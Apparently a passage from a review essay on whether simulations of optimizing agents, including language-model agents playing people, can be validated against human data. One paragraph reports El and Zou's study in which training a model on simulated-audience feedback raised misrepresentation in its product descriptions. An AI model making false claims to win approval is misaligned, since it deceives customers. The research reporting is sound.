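The simulations of how a population drifts towards a proxy are all in the first row. Smaldino and McElreath collected evidence on real research, but it doesn't confirm their model. They found no trend in the statistical power of published studies. In the model, power rises to its maximum if it can change. If only effort can change, power is constant by assumption, so the lack of a trend isn't a prediction of the model. Estimating false-positive rates in the same field over several decades would be a better test.

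Immorlica and colleagues checked their formal model of clickbait against people's ratings of tweets. The correlation between tricks and quality had the predicted sign, but at 0.13 it accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation.

El and Zou tested one of their simulated results on people. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated audience. The human figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the close match is partly luck. Still, training clearly made the descriptions more appealing to people.

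This confirms the gain in M for one model and one task, but not the loss in G. People also checked how accurately the automatic grader identified faults, but the reported rise in misrepresentation comes from training on a simulated audience. Real customers might reward false claims more or less than GPT-4o-mini does when simulating them.

### Whether language models make simulated people more realistic

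Many recent simulations, including El and Zou's, use language models to play people. These agents can remember, argue and respond to situations the modeller didn't foresee. This addresses the long-standing complaint that simulated people follow crude rules. However, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of these simulations and concluded that language models may make simulations harder to validate.

Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable. In some cases the judge was a language model. Most of the studies used a single run, although the same model can respond differently each time. Cost is one obstacle to repeating runs. At the mid-2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg use, a run with 100 agents costs between $5 and $100, depending on the model, so 1,000 runs to vary two parameters would cost between $5,000 and $100,000. They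 also warn that a model trained on social science papers may be repeating a published finding when the finding appears to emerge from the agents' interactions.

Their search ended in March 2025, and some later studies used much harder tests. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) addresses the problem that a researcher can make a language model match almost any data by trying enough instructions. If people who divide $20 with a stranger give away between $6 and $9, an agent told to pick a number from 6 to 9 will match them perfectly, but the same instruction is useless when there is only $5 to divide. An agent told that it is self-interested but fair may handle both amounts.

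Manning and Horton therefore gave their agents instructions based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason. They tuned the mix of agents on fewer than 200 human choices in one game and checked it on variants of that game. They then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the tuned agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as agents without such instructions did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited reasoning did.

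The random sample makes this strong evidence for that whole family of games, and preregistration limited the researchers' freedom to choose a favourable analysis. Both authors have a financial interest in a simulation company. The ratios suggest that the untuned agents predicted people slightly less well than the Nash equilibrium did, so researchers who ask an untuned model to play a person can't rely on this result. The result concerns people's first move in a game, before they have learned how others behave.

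*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on survey responses. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorization can't be the only explanation. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects.

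The model was much worse at predicting the size of effects. The economist Bickley, commenting on the study, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such an error can grow in a system with feedback. Suppose that each bank's forecast in the lending example adds 0.2 times its value to the default rate, but a simulation uses 0.4. With three banks, 15 percent of borrowers would default after retraining, but the simulation would predict 100 percent.

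LLM agents simulate people more accurately when given more information about them. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes agents that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced the people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that training also helps. A model trained on individual responses to experiments matched the spread of human answers in new studies 26 percent better than the original model did.

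### From individual answers to interacting groups

Surveys record each person's responses separately, but models of many optimizers depend on how people respond to one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this interaction directly by repeating an experiment with language models in place of people, keeping the same payoffs and networks. In the original experiment, hundreds of people arranged in a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours.

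Nine models behaved very differently, and the researchers continued with the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human level. Its agents cooperated less after the first few rounds and then levelled off, as people had, but they varied less than people did. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data but didn't correct the responses to neighbours.

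Too little variety among simulated agents could change the answer to the question about many weak optimizers. In the simulation by Almirall and colleagues, cascades were much rarer when all firms had the same threshold, so a simulation whose agents are too similar could miss a cascade that a real population would produce.

Agents may also optimize harder than the people they represent. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites a finding by Kitadai and colleagues that agents with stronger reasoning tend to produce results closer to the theoretical optimum than to people's behavior in experiments. More capable models could therefore be worse substitutes for weak human optimizers.

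The format of a prompt can also change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and varied the format of the player's character description, using a paragraph or a table, for example, without changing its meaning. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed by up to 76 percentage points, and another model's by 1 point. A researcher who tried only one format could mistake its effect for a social mechanism. Ye and colleagues argue that checks can be modest for a simulation meant to suggest hypotheses but should be most thorough for one meant to guide policy.

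Resemblance to people matters less when the agents represent AI systems. In El and Zou's experiment, the sellers are language models doing what language models might really do, and only the audience stands in for people. The models that ran rival vending-machine businesses were also doing what language models might really do. The main uncertainty in these experiments is whether other models, or the same ones with different instructions, would behave the same way.

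### The case for unrealistic models

Modellers can reply that they were not aiming for realism. Larooij and Törnberg describe a tradition, going back to the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model, of using simulations as thought experiments. These models are useful because they are simple enough for people to see why an outcome occurs. They can show that a mechanism can produce the outcome, but not that it is the real cause or how large its effect is.

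Smaldino and McElreath's simulation shows that research methods can deteriorate even when no researcher cheats or responds deliberately to incentives. Its scale of effort from 1 to 100 is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect that conclusion. The choice of scale would matter if someone used the simulation to estimate what share of published findings are false.

The defence is weaker for complicated models. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeller can produce almost any outcome, so producing a particular one shows little. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the defence applies at all to simulations with language models, because nobody can fully trace why the agents act as they do. They suggest using these simulations mainly to explore ideas at an early stage.

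The simple models of Smaldino and McElreath and of Stewart and Plotkin also show that opposite outcomes are possible. Which outcome to expect depends on whether effort helps a laboratory choose true hypotheses. Rerunning either simulation would not settle this, but researchers could investigate it by comparing how often the hypotheses of careful and careless laboratories hold up in rigorous independent tests.
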